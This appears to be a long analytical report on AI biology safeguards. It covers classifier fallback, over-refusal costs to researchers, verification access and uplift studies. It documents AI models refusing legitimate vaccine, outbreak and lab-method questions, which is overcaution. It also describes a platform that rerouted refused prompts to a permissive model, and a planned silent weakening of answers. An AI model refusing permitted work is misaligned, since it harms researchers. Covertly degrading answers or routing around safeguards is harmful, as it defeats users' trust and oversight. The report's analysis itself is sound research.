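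Anthropic had commercial reasons to make the change. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls the interventions a major criticism from developers. It quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. These commercial reasons make it important to have evidence about how the revised classifier handles dangerous requests, as well as about customer satisfaction, though they don't make the revision unsafe.

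Biology blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the two reductions are comparable, 9% of the blocks at launch remain (0.15 × 0.60). Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so a virologist might barely notice the change.

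### Whether dangerous requests still trigger the classifier

The August post's only evidence on this point is one sentence, in which Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The post gives no detection rate for either classifier, so "generally" could mean 99% or 80%.

The drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the revised classifier still catches hostile requests, because they are too rare to change the figure much. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that ten of 100,000 biology requests are hostile, and that the original classifier flagged 95,000 requests, including all ten. If the revised classifier flags 14,240 benign requests, fallbacks drop by 85.00% if it also flags all ten hostile ones and by 85.01% if it misses them all.

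The 85% fall also doesn't show whether Anthropic just raised the threshold or, as it says, trained a classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of request. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the update as a loosening of the guardrails. Both descriptions may be partly right. Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving to allow more content, and a better classifier can make that move safe, though it still involves some trade-off.

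A classifier that blocks nearly all biology is hard to fool by disguising a dangerous request as harmless biology, because it blocks harmless biology too. Detailed exceptions for school and clinical questions make the classifier more useful, but they also make dangerous requests harder to detect, because the classifier has to recognise those presented as school or clinical questions.

A convincing test would run both classifiers on the same dangerous prompts and publish the two detection rates. BioTIER's 398 restricted prompts would be a natural choice for testing plain requests. If the new classifier flagged all 398, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.8% of similar requests. Disguised requests would need a separate test in which people try to get past the filter. Repeating the June exam questions would measure usefulness and take little work, since the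 write-up describes its questions and scripts.

The Fable 5.1 announcement gives more detail on the robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards than on that of the biology ones. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test its cybersecurity filters and reports no evidence of a critical failure. The biology passage covers the model's capabilities. Experts probed the model, and a tabletop exercise paired biologists with AI specialists to test whether the models could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its safety policy, so it left the safeguards unchanged. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, quotes the system card as applying the "same expanded safeguards" on dual-use biology as before.

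That assessment supports keeping a strong safeguard, but it doesn't show that the narrowed classifier works as well as the broad one. Anthropic similarly claimed that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's, and the coverage in Help Net Security gives no detection rate for Fable 5.2 either.

### What a weaker answer costs

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much users lose when a weaker model answers the blocked questions. In the June test, Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions, but Opus 4.8 answered every one of them. If each blocked question had gone to Opus 4.8, every user would have received an answer, and the loss would have been the difference in quality between the two models' answers.

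This loss is measurable. Let r be the share of requests that go to the fallback model and get an answer there, and n the share that get no answer at all. Let Q be the quality of an answer, for example the chance that it is correct. Then

average loss = r × (Q of the top model − Q of the fallback model) + n × Q of the top model

Suppose that Fable 5 would have answered 95% of the flagged exam questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 93%. For simplicity, this calculation applies those two averages to all flagged requests. With fallback, the average loss over all 120 questions is 0.36 × 2, or about 0.7 percentage points. With refusal, the classifier fires just as often, but the loss is 0.36 × 95, or about 34 points.

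For research tasks, n won't be zero, because Opus 5's own safeguards will stop some of the work that Fable hands over.

The difference between models can also be much larger on research tasks than on exam questions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, which now takes over flagged biology requests, scored 29.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks.

| Model | Score | Lead over Opus 5, in points |
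|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | −4.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 23.6 |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | 45.6 |

The first gap is within the margin of error, so this evidence shows no measurable loss from a handover from Fable 5 to Opus 5. The later gaps are large. If flagged biology requests resembled these tasks, the loss per fallback would have nearly doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, from 23.6 to 45.6 points. That would more than cancel the 40% drop in the number of fallbacks, since 0.60 × 45.6 is 27.4 points, which is still above 23.6.

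This is only an illustration, because the benchmark isn't confined to biology and Fable's scores include tasks that its safeguards affected. The user is no worse off in absolute terms, since Opus 5 still gives the same answer. But a biologist competing with colleagues in other fields falls further behind each time the top model improves and the fallback model doesn't.

Comparing Fable with Mythos is cleaner, since they share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% on the same benchmark, 0.7 points above Fable, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On this mix of tasks, then, the safeguards barely lowered the average score. Repeating the comparison on a sample of legitimate biology requests that Fable's classifier flags would show how much the safeguards reduce its usefulness to biologists. Experts who didn't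 know which model had answered could grade the replies and record errors, omissions and refusals. Anthropic could run this study, or an institution with access to Mythos could run it independently.

Such a test would have to record which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers in the early evaluations of Fable 5 had to search the logs to separate Fable's answers from those of Opus 4.8. Most of them used the API, where fallback is off by default. Two careful laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model if one measured refusals with fallback off and the other measured a mixture of two models with fallback on.

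Users can see when a question has been switched to Opus, so a biologist can check the answer more carefully or take the question elsewhere. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI on his blog, drew attention to a different safeguard that Anthropic announced with Fable 5. The company planned to weaken Claude's answers, without telling the user, when it suspected that someone was using Claude to develop a competing model. Silent weakening would make it harder for users to take either precaution, and nearly impossible for outsiders to measure the loss of quality.

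Anthropic's case for falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 5 is that Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help. This protection depends on Opus 5 being weaker at biology, which also makes it less useful to biologists. Legitimate and dangerous work draw on many of the same skills, so a fallback that barely hinders researchers may not hinder an attacker much either.

That gap is now small in at least one area. On a test of designing protein binders, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model released in September, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, which put it ahead of Mythos 5.1, the version Anthropic had restricted only weeks earlier. As Opus models improve, protection will have to depend more on their own safeguards and less on the handover.

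### Access for verified biologists

Anthropic uses verification to accommodate professional biologists, a practice that predates Fable. It was already exempting some users from its classifiers when it introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information.

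When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists access to a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. Export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

With Mythos 5.1 in September, the arrangement became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The first participants had already enrolled, but the programme was invitation-only and Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, whose biology safeguards can hinder the same researchers.

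By November, organisations working in biomedical research could apply for Mythos through the "recently expanded" programme (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A drug company with confidential compounds may find that condition harder to accept than the vetting. Anthropic is testing a system that would store this data on the customer's own infrastructure.

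In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world, with standard seats free for a year. This helps laboratories with small budgets, but a virologist with a free seat still needs verification before she can use Fable's underlying model for her work.

OpenAI also vets institutions through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions with service agreements. It reviews their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It restricts its GPT-Rosalind model in a similar way.

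Both companies check the institution, which makes sense as a way to limit risk. An institution can supervise its staff, investigate suspicious requests and lose its access if something goes wrong, whereas a lone applicant with a doctorate offers none of these safeguards. But an institution can employ someone with bad intentions, so the provider still needs to monitor use after granting access. Requiring a service agreement or a security review also favours large companies and rich universities over small laboratories that may be doing equally valuable work.

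To show that verification makes up for the research that Fable still blocks, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to report how many institutions apply, how many they accept, and how long decisions take. They would also have to measure how often the lighter safeguards interrupt verified scientists. An approval that takes three months is little help to a researcher whose grant deadline is two months away, and that delay won't show up in the number of fallbacks on the public model.

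## What blocked requests cost working biologists

Someone whose biology question is blocked may lose a minute or have a project stall, and a refusal rate counts both the same. Most evidence about the size of the loss comes from individual accounts, including one about a vaccine project, one about an outbreak and one about a laboratory method.

### Three accounts of blocked work

Lassa fever is a sometimes fatal viral disease that people in West Africa catch mainly from rodents. After it resurged in Nigeria, the federal government asked researchers to develop vaccines. One researcher who responded works with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and can carry vaccine components. The researcher planned to use reverse vaccinology, in which a computer analyses a pathogen's genome to predict which fragments, called epitopes, the immune system would recognise. The researcher asked ChatGPT,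 Claude and DeepSeek how the Lassa virus's genetic diversity in Nigeria should guide the choice of sequences.

By the researcher's account, ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave much more, including help designing the epitopes, which the researcher is now ready to test. The known setback from the refusals is two unproductive attempts and a change of tool. The account includes no transcripts, model versions or estimate of the time lost, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT and Claude withheld something essential. If the epitopes fail after months in the laboratory, DeepSeek's help will have set the researcher back more than the refusals did.

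The stakes were higher in the second case, but the evidence is thinner. Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, another virus carried by rodents. Its account is a single sentence, which doesn't give the question, the version of Claude or the length of any delay.

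The outbreak was probably the one aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius in spring 2026. According to *A rodent virus goes to sea*, an article on a Springer Nature site for researchers, it took a month to identify the cause as Andes hantavirus, the only hantavirus that spreads directly between people. Contact tracing covered 33 countries by then, and three people died.

Nothing published shows that Claude delayed the CDC by a day, though a lost day can matter in such an outbreak. Stobbe (2026), in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*, describes failings unrelated to chatbots: the agency had not quickly sent investigators, held a news conference or issued timely alerts to doctors. It is also unclear how the researchers were using Claude. NOTUS reported that the CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had earlier disabled staff access after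 President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Access may have returned by the time of the outbreak, or the researchers may have used Claude some other way.

A filter could plausibly have caused trouble, though. In May, pell, an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News, reported that Opus 4.7 had paused a general question about hantavirus vaccines and offered an older model instead (*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*).

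The third account is the best documented. In clinical metagenomics, a laboratory sequences the genetic material in a patient's sample to identify the microbe causing an illness. Most of that material is human, so some laboratories first break open the human cells and destroy their DNA. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a question about how one such method works and why it works best in a salty solution. He and Bede Constantinides asked several models this question in September and published the results as *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) on Constantinides's website, bede.im. Quick graded the answers. The table shows seven of the nine runs.

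| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3.5 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4.5 min |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 | – |

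All the models except the two Claude ones are open-weight. The ranking means little, because it rests on one question, one grader and one run at each setting, and DeepSeek's grade moved by 25 points when only the effort setting changed. The refusal is more informative, because Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the question that Opus 5.5 wouldn't. An automatic handover to Opus 5 would therefore have given Quick a good answer. Without the handover, he would have had to pay for a second run and wait seven minutes.

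The three accounts show that people doing legitimate work have had requests refused. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers whose requests are answered rarely write about it.

### Losses that a refusal rate doesn't count

The benign intervention rate, B, gives every blocked request the same weight. Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 2,000 benign requests, so B is 5% no matter who sent them. If all 100 come from students who each lose five minutes, they lose about eight hours in total. If 99 come from students and the last holds up a ten-person outbreak team for two eight-hour days, the total is about 168 hours.

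Repeated attempts also take time. If a scientist gets an answer on the fourth try, the provider's logs don't record the half hour spent rewording the question, or whether the answer addressed the original one.

Inconsistent refusals are a further problem, because people can't plan work around a tool that might stop helping tomorrow. Constantinides and Quick say that Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and about k-mers (short stretches of sequence of a fixed length) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Mahato's repeated runs seem to point the other way, since the provider's decision on a given prompt never changed. Both observations can be right, because a filter may make the same decision when the same text is resubmitted and still give different results on different days if the provider has updated it or if the user's files and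 earlier messages are different.

Money is a small part of the loss when a refusal comes early. Quick's refused run cost two cents. All nine runs together cost $4.59, which a scientist paid $50 an hour earns in under six minutes. A refusal near the end of the Opus 5 run would have wasted up to $2.15, and agents that work for hours can cost far more.

Work that people stop attempting is the hardest loss to count. In July the physician Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which Fable 5 appeared to refuse a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. He wrote that he would waste no more time on the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. If he kept to that, he generated no more refusals to count. Other researchers may keep using an assistant but avoid asking it about pathogens.

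A filter can look better than it is when the people it refuses most stop using the assistant. Suppose 100 biologists ask ten questions each. Ten are virologists, who have half their questions refused, and the other 90 have 2% refused. The overall refusal rate is 6.8%, or 68 of 1,000 questions. If the virologists give up, the rate falls to 2%, although the filter hasn't changed and the virologists now get nothing from the assistant.

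### How refusals compound over a long analysis

An agent may need dozens of steps to clean a dataset, compare genomes and draw a figure. If each step has a probability r of refusal, the steps are independent and one refusal ends the run, then over n steps

share of analyses halted = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If each step of a 20-step analysis has a 3% chance of refusal, refusals will stop about 46% of these analyses (1 − 0.97^20). The same rate would barely bother someone asking single questions. To keep the share of stopped analyses below 5%, the refusal rate per step would have to be under about 0.26%.

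In this example, an analysis has finished eight or nine steps on average when it is halted. If the agent can save its work, a scientist can do the refused step by hand and carry on; otherwise, that work is lost. Restarting until a run succeeds would take an average of 28 steps for a 20-step analysis, assuming each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the filter reacts to something fixed in the data, such as the name of the virus, every attempt will stop at the same place.

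The weakest assumption here is that refusals at different steps are independent. If 3% of projects were instead refused at every step and the rest never were, the average rate per step would still be 3%, but only 3% of analyses would stop. Real refusals probably fall between these two cases, because they cluster by subject but also depend on what the agent writes or opens along the way. Compared with independent refusals, clustered ones halt fewer analyses in total and concentrate them among fewer people.

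The chance of interruption compounds over the steps of an analysis. If each step has a 1% chance of being blocked, a researcher finishes about 82% of 20-step analyses without interruption, compared with about 12% if the chance is 10%.

### Who meets the most refusals

The biologists whose requests are blocked more often are mostly those who work on dangerous organisms to protect others from them. A vaccine designer, an outbreak investigator and someone developing a diagnostic test all have to name the pathogen, ask how it spreads or causes disease, and work with its sequence. On BioTIER, Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless questions near the boundary about three times as often as ordinary ones. The August update to Fable 5's classifier probably widened the relative gap on that model, since Anthropic left virology restricted.

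A different filter may not help a biologist whose subject triggers most filters. The open classifiers that LatchBio tested tended to flag the same routine tasks, including the malaria-control project.

The burden also falls unevenly across countries. Lassa virus is on the US select-agent list and needs the highest level of laboratory containment. American biosecurity officials see it as an exotic threat, but in Nigeria it causes a recurring local disease. A safeguard that treats the virus's name as a warning sign will often inconvenience a Nigerian laboratory that studies Lassa fever, but rarely an American cancer laboratory.

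B leaves out some of this burden. RefusalBench would class a protein-design request about Lassa virus as dual-use, so refusing one from a vaccine designer would not change the model's benign intervention rate.

Specialists disagree about which requests are benign, so relabelling such requests wouldn't settle the matter. In September Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work on viruses or toxins that someone could misuse, without claiming that the researchers meant harm. The Greek news site Dnews reports in *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* that the virologist Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. If Andersen is right, blocking such work hinders science, though some of that harm may be justified if Anthropic is right about the potential for misuse.

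### The lack of survey data

No known survey measures how much work biologists have lost to refusals. The refusal rates that Wintermute and colleagues measured in agents show how often work might stop, but not how much each stoppage sets the work back. In a statement quoted by LatchBio, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the benchmark's authors, describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". He is one user, and his company helped build the benchmark.

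Providers could better estimate how blocked requests affect biologists by using data they already hold, such as how often a blocked user rephrases, switches model or stops using the service. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The article gives no estimate of how many researchers that would affect.

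A useful survey would randomly sample members of scientific societies, to reach people who have given up on these tools as well as current users. Respondents would report what they were trying to do when a request was blocked, how long the block delayed them and what they did next. A trial would give stronger evidence. A provider could randomly assign vetted laboratories to standard or lighter safeguards and compare how long they took to finish the same kinds of analysis.

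### Whether blocked users can go elsewhere

Defenders of strict safeguards may reply that a blocked scientist can rephrase the question, use another model or apply for access. If these options work, most refusals delay the scientist by only minutes.

Rephrasing is the weakest of the three for the people in these accounts. Someone designing a Lassa vaccine can't avoid mentioning Lassa virus. A scientist who rewords a legitimate question six times could also look to an automated monitor like someone trying to get around restrictions. Anthropic said that the researchers in all five of its September cases had tried to get around its restrictions, and OpenAI may apply extra checks to an account because of its recent activity.

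The evidence that switching models works is much stronger. Switching got the Lassa researcher at least as far as designs to test, and in Quick's comparison every open-weight model gave a usable answer. CDC staff probably had alternatives too, since Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini remained available to the department's employees. So the typical loss from a single blocked question may well be small.

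The reply is less convincing for long projects and for users who can't easily check the answer. Quick found that the models nearly always got facts right but often repeated one of two doubtful claims from the published literature. As an expert in the method, he noticed these claims were doubtful, but a doctoral student might not. Institutions also restrict which tools their staff may use, as the HHS ban shows, and moving a half-finished analysis to another agent takes time.

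Applying for access helps only those who are eligible and can wait. When Opus 5.5 refused Quick's question in September, Anthropic's verification programme was invitation-only, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to US organisations, which excluded laboratories in Birmingham and Nigeria. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic similarly argues that OpenAI leaves scientists in Brazil and other countries with blanket refusals by restricting useful capabilities to selected institutions.

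These programmes are meant for institutions like the CDC, which should be easy to vet. But an agency that applies after an outbreak begins will have to wait for approval while the disease spreads, so public-health agencies and the laboratories that support them need to enrol beforehand. Providers could speed up enrolment by approaching national public-health institutes first, starting in countries where the restricted pathogens are endemic.

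## Whether selective refusal lowers the risk of biological misuse

A selective safeguard intervenes more often on risky prompts than on benign ones. This lowers the risk of an attack only if four other conditions hold. First, the safeguard must reduce the amount of dangerous help in the answers that reach a hostile user. Second, the user must be able to do less without that help. Third, the user must not be able to make up for the loss with a substitute. Fourth, the result must be fewer or less harmful attacks. At best, refusal benchmarks provide evidence about only the first condition.

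### From a refused prompt to a prevented attack

A simple product makes the gaps easier to see. It is rough accounting and comes from none of the studies:

harm averted = R × U × L × H

- R is the share of dangerous help that the safeguard removes from the answers a hostile user receives.
- U is the amount by which that help would have raised the chance of a successful attack.
- L is the share of this rise that the person loses for good, because no other source restores it.
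- H is the harm at stake, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the harm each would do if it succeeded.

Suppose R is 0.9 and U is one percentage point. If other sources restore nine-tenths of the lost help, L is 0.1 and the safeguard lowers the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points. If they restore only a tenth, L is 0.9 and the same refusal rate lowers the chance by 0.81 points. If U or L is zero, even a perfect safeguard does not lower the chance of success. The earlier threshold calculations combined U, L and H in a single number, h, which is one reason h is hard to estimate.

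Selectivity relates only to R, and the link is loose. A provider can raise selectivity by blocking fewer students, which leaves R unchanged. Adding a warning also counts towards selectivity, even though it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. The risky prompts come from benchmark authors, and real attackers may ask for different things and word their requests differently.

### What an edited answer still contains

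Unlike an outright refusal, a redacted answer still contains text, so someone has to judge whether the dangerous part is gone. In Study 5, Mahato tested whether language models could make this judgment. Three models acted as verifiers, comparing two versions of an answer and scoring both on several criteria at once, such as whether the answer put steps in order or gave exact values.

Mahato made 240 of the 600 test pairs by adding a passage to a saved answer or deleting one from it, so that the correct result was known in advance. The passages were harmless templates with placeholders where the biology would be. One told the reader to complete a first unnamed action before a second. Mahato checked whether each verifier's score on the matching criterion moved in the right direction. Other pairs tested whether the verifier noticed a wrong or missing answer. Mahato set the pass marks before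 collecting the 7,200 judgments, and no verifier met them.

| Verifier | Correct direction | Correct on its worst criterion | Verdict reversed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 90% | At least 80% | At most 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.4% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| o4-mini | 40.6% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 14.2% |

In an earlier audit that used the same scoring method, the verifiers mostly gave both versions the same scores and rarely scored the wrong one higher. Gemini gave identical scores for about 92% of the edits that added or deleted a template sentence. A deployer can't determine from identical scores whether an edit mattered.

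The low agreement was partly due to how Mahato asked the question. When Mahato asked about one criterion at a time on the same 240 template edits and let the verifier reply only "more", "less" or "the same", agreement with the correct direction rose from 46% to 93% for Claude, from 21% to 89% for o4-mini and from 13% to 79% for Gemini.

Study 6 measured the effects of these two changes separately and together, using 240 new edits and 8,640 judgments. Judging one criterion at a time raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. Using ordinal scores, which only rank the two versions, instead of numerical ones raised it by 10.8 points. Each change helped more when combined with the other. The verifiers were right 71.7% of the time with both changes and 53.3% with neither. Also asking them to locate the changed passage lowered accuracy by 22.4 points, mainly because Claude and Gemini often broke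 the strict reply format. In one version of that test, only three of Claude's 480 replies were usable, though all three were correct.

An accuracy of 71.7% is still well below 90%. Study 6 also had no pairs in which nothing relevant had changed, so it didn't measure how often a verifier reports a removal that never happened. Even a perfect score would only have shown that a verifier can spot a template sentence. Judging a real redaction also requires knowing which details matter to someone doing the work, and whether a reader could work out the missing details from the rest of the answer or a textbook.

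For now, a deployer can't assume that a redaction removed anything important, because the moderator may have deleted a harmless sentence and left a useful one. The same uncertainty applies to the hedged answers in RefusalBench. Human experts could check a sample, but they would have to read hazardous material and might disagree about what counts as useful.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second factor, U, depends on what people can do with the answers. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading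 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three tasks in the core sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
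|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by only one person on the main outcome, which could easily be chance. The LLM group's advantage in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among regular attenders. The LLM group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

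So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model after seeing the results. The estimate was that LLM access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that the effect is positive was 85.5%.

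Because the provider-side classifiers were off, these figures give a rough upper limit on how much such filters could reduce success among novices like these. A perfect filter would return the LLM group to the level of the internet group. If the true ratio is 1.42, that would cut success on a typical task by about 30% (1 − 1/1.42 = 0.30). The cut would be about 62% at the top of the interval, and there would be none at a ratio of 1 or below. For completion of the whole sequence, the trial found no gain that a filter could remove.

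This ceiling applies only to novices and to the models of mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Participants often failed to make full use of those models. Some never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt would be, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

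The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over its design or implementation, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

### Novices at a computer

The gain was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a technical background alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one of these conditions.

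LLM access raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts using only the internet 22.2%. The comparison with the experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30.

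The models working alone often did better than the people using them. A novice may ask a poorly worded question or reject a correct answer, so a model's benchmark score can predict U poorly.

LLMs gave participants no measurable advantage on one long virology task. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given all the participants the key scientific paper. If so, the paper was a good substitute for the LLM and had already provided most of what it could add. The evidence is limited because the instructions accidentally left out part of the task.

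Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with LLM access gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and infer that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. The figure comes from free-form notes that participants wrote after each task, which a language model searched for complaints about safety filters. The researchers did not ask participants directly about such difficulty, so someone who met a refusal, switched to another model and didn't mention it would count among the 89.6%.

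The labels also have problems. The same process assigned "LLM refusal" to the notes of 24.7% of participants with LLMs and 22.1% of those without, even though the second group had no model that could refuse them. The reported percentages fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so they may not count individual participants. The finding is still informative, since participants seriously obstructed by refusals would probably have mentioned it, but it can't support a precise estimate of how little the safeguards did.

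The paper also argues that a plausible wrong answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a refusal reveals that a safeguard has acted and prompts the user to look elsewhere. The study didn't test this directly, since it gave no participants misleading answers. Deliberately giving wrong answers would also be dangerous, because filters often misjudge legitimate requests. A clinician or vaccine researcher may act on a convincing false answer, whereas after a refusal they could look elsewhere.

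Neither study compared results with safeguards on and off. Hong and colleagues turned the classifiers off for everyone in the LLM group, so they measured the gain from LLMs without filters. The gain Zhang and colleagues measured was what remained when participants could use many models with whatever safeguards they had. The difference between the two results would not show the effect of a safeguard, because the studies used different tasks, participants and measures.

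The two studies suggest that U varies by stage. LLMs helped novices a great deal with questions and code, but much less with completing lab work. If a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back, refusing questions about the other stages may barely change their chance of success. Trained scientists already have that skill and might gain more from help with design and analysis, but neither study compared trained scientists with and without LLMs.

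### Anthropic's five cases

Evidence about real users comes mainly from the providers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. McPhillips reported for CNN that the company found about 35 "distinct research efforts" with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period.

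The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator also changed the platform so that prompts Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit the written results.

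In the second case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on its stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis.

The third case involved a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the stated goal was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins.

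These cases give some evidence about the factors in the product. The first involves a substitute, which lowers L. The second suggests that a safeguard can lower the quality of help without stopping a project, though the only estimate of the effect comes from the company that built the safeguard. The third could be a missed threat or a correct decision to help with legitimate science, depending on what the research was for.

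Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether selective refusal lowers the risk of biological misuse. Volz reports in the New York Times that the company couldn't determine whether the research it blocked was legitimate or nefarious (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

The virologist Kristian Andersen objected that much of the work was basic biology. His objection has merit, because studying how a virus adapts to mammals can help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early, as Anthropic accepts. The users also hid their locations, but this is ambiguous evidence for suspicion, because any scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve would have to do the same to use Claude, even for work on a vaccine.

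Anthropic reasonably replies that innocent researchers can contribute to a hostile programme. It cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. But this argument is hard to test, because if a stated wish to do harm suggests an unsophisticated attacker, and a sophisticated one would claim an innocent purpose, almost any dual-use project can look suspicious. The company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, and in some cases the organism, partly to protect the people involved. As a result, outside virologists cannot check its judgement.

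The figure of 35 is therefore not a count of attempted attacks. If efforts continued at that rate, there would be about 420 a year. If one in 100 were hostile, there would be about four hostile efforts a year, and if one in 10,000 were, there would be about one every 24 years. No published evidence shows which share is closer to the truth, and H is proportional to that share.

### Why refusals may still reduce risk

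Refusals could lower risk even if every blocked user eventually finds the missing information, because a refusal can also draw attention to the user. In Anthropic's first case, one blocked request led investigators to a whole platform, and they shared its details with other AI companies and government authorities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes this as a routine sequence in which staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, ban the accounts and use the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

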